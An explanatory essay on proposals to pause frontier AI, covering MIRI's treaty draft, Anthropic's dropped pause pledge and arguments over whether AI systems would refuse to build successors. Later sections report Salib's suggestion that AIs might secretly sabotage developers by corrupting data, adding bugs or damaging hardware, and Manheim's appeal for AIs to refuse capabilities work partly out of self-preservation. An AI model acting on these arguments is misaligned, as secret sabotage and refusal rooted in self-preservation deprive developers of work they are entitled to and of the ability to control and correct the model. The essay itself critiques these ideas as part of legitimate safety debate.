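MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country, because an agreement between those two alone would probably hold only until the next country caught up, perhaps in a couple of years. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would stop developers from training new models like some that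 already exist, though people could keep using the existing ones.

Since members wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build stronger systems within the computing limit. Research is harder for inspectors to detect than chips, so the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

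The draft admits that this would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. It also says the political will doesn't exist yet. Time may also be short, because the treaty is meant to stop progress before AI systems can automate AI research, and METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for this by July 2026.

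The best-known call to stop leaves nearly all these details open. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Requiring scientific consensus addresses how likely disaster is, and requiring public buy-in addresses whose risk tolerance should count.

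Signers disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it isn't a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Their reasons also differ. Russell cites the chance of extinction that developers themselves acknowledge, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that superintelligence would probably break the system on which human civilisation runs. A short statement can attract many signatures because people with different reasons can all accept it, but governments would have to settle these differences before they could write a law.

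The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because the 95% who didn't support unregulated development may include people who want a regulated race or have no opinion.

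### Companies that would stop if others did

Anthropic once promised to pause development in some circumstances even if no other developer did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed the precautions models would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

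Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

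This is the argument about the less careful rival, and it depends on the same conditions. Anthropic has to be safer than the companies that would take its place, and it has to stay safer under competition. Critics think dropping the pledge is a sign that competition is eroding that difference. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

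Judging by the race model, this loss of trust matters most in the middle range, where each side does best by copying the other. A builder there has no selfish reason to pause alone, but it has a strong reason to pause if others will and to help verify that everyone has. A company that abandons a promise to pause alone makes a joint pause harder to arrange, even if it sincerely wants one, because its next promise will be less believable.

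Some people in the industry have since tried to make stopping together more practical. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Having the option to slow down would be valuable even if slowing down turned out to be unnecessary.

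Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out more specific proposals that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

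A law like this would answer Anthropic's complaint about American competitors, because it would slow all of them equally, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. A wait of 60 to 90 days is useful if tests can find the problem in that time and the government is willing to act on the results, but MIRI thinks decades may be necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules in their own favour, Axios reported in December. They might well gain from such rules, but that doesn't show whether the rules would reduce the risk.

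### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

AI systems are starting to help build stronger AI systems. If people should refuse to build something smarter than themselves, AI systems may have the same reasons to refuse.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that it would. Accounts of AI catastrophe usually assume that an AI which could improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he replies that the standard reasons for people to fear a smarter AI are also reasons for an AI to fear a smarter successor. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand. An AI needs only to act as if it had such motives.)

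His example starts with an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI soon starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. The first AI might try to avoid this by copying its own goal into the successor. But if each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor is then a stronger competitor.

The first AI could instead share a single score with its successor for all the paper clips they make. Salib thinks this would fail too, because an AI may learn to care about something other than its score. Suppose the first AI earned its score by bending metal and came to value bending. The successor might discover that casting metal is more efficient and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

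Something like this has happened in experiments. Researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which needed a key, in settings with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, even though half of them were useless.

Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the aims it wants. He expects them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right aims. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore stop to work on that last problem first, which would give people time to solve it themselves. If giving a successor the right aims turned out to be easier than improving AI, the AI wouldn't stop, but people could probably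 solve the problem soon too.

Salib predicted that progress would level off for a while at around human ability, at least if AI systems had any say. There is little sign of this so far. Companies keep releasing stronger models, and the models increasingly help with the research. This doesn't refute Salib, who warned that people might push ahead themselves, but the restraint he expected from AI systems isn't yet slowing anyone down. He found that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI should fear another, but that doesn't show that an AI would act on the argument.

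One reply to Salib is that an AI may be much better than people at checking its successor's goals. It could study its own program and training, run many copies of itself, and start from methods that had already produced a system with its aims. Salib answers that learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so the AI can't check them any better than we can. That may be true of an AI with roughly human ability, but it is less convincing for one that is much better than people at research. Such an AI could solve the problem for itself and then build successors that kept its aims, which would be good for people only if those aims were already good for them.

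An AI might also improve itself in small steps that seem safe. It could move to faster processors, add specialised tools, or make temporary copies and delete them after each task. Salib doubts that these steps are safe. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy with the same goal would compete with the original, and a mind that runs thousands of times faster may develop different priorities. These risks are real but don't seem large enough to stop every AI. Each small improvement could also make the system better at checking the next one, so a cautious AI might still end up far beyond human ability.

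A careful AI that holds back, like a careful company, could lose to a careless AI or to human developers who carry on. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they might show each other their code, an AI could predict an exact copy of itself, and there might be only a few of them at first. He suggests that they could stop people from building superintelligence by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. People might welcome the result, but they would already have lost control of any AI that secretly sabotaged its developers, and would have no assurance about what it would do next.

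David Manheim proposes that AI systems refuse to help build more capable ones. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which he wrote largely for near-future AI systems to read, argues that models doing this research are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that companies tend to discard old models when better ones arrive. Companies will also try to shape each new generation to their own purposes, so a model has little reason to expect its successors to share its values.

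A model that didn't mind being replaced might still have reason to refuse. Manheim argues that if people lose control, no particular AI will necessarily gain it. Unrestrained competition could be almost as bad for AI systems as for people. He thinks AI systems should only do research that clearly favours safety over capability.

He doubts this will work. If a model refuses, a company can retrain it until it complies, or use another model. AI systems may also end up in the same situation as people, where each gains by continuing even though all would be better off if everyone stopped.

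His appeal to self-preservation has a further problem, because an AI that refuses to build its replacement in order to survive may also resist being switched off or corrected, which would make it more dangerous. An AI that refuses because the work endangers people avoids this problem, but it faces the same decision as a human builder. It has to judge how likely disaster is, what people would gain, and whether somebody less careful would do the work instead.

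### Approving a design without knowing what it will do

Neither people nor AI systems can predict everything a smarter successor will do, according to Vinge's principle. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude that an AI has to approve its successor's design on more general grounds. They call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

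Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves but trusted it because they understood how it searched through possible games. So being unable to predict a system's actions is not a sufficient reason for anyone, including an AI, to refuse to build it. The question is whether a builder can have equally good reasons to trust a system that acts in the whole world, rather than only in chess.

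Early work on this used formal logic and ran into a problem. Suppose an AI will approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can't check each action individually, so it reasons that the successor will act only after proving the action safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system, the AI is claiming that its own system never proves anything false.

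Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle arises in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and presents two logics that avoid it.

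An agent can avoid the contradiction by trusting its future self without any reason, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such an agent may put off a task forever, because at every moment it trusts itself to do the task later.

More recent work uses probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected value would not want to change the way it makes decisions. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in advance. Such an agent never wants to change itself, but the theorem leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is trusting a later self whose choices the agent can't foresee.

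Another of their theorems does cover an agent that doesn't know what it will do later, only the rule by which it will choose. The agent still has no reason to interfere. But the theorem makes strong assumptions. Each change the agent could make to itself can affect only one later response. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice to be at least as high as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost breaks the rule against predicting a smarter agent.

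They call their results mathematical sketches. In a later paper, Demski dropped the assumption that an agent's changes to itself always work as intended. He calls this an incremental improvement in the *Understanding Trust project update*. The work is still far from describing present AI models, because the theorem assumes an agent that is certain of its own decision rule, whereas training produces models whose rules nobody can write down.

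Progress on Vingean reflection could make AI-built successors safer or more dangerous, because it could help an AI pass on its aims reliably, whether they are good or bad. An AI with bad aims would then lose the reason for caution that Salib describes. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski acknowledges that researchers might completely solve the problem of how one AI can trust another and still learn little about when people can trust an AI.
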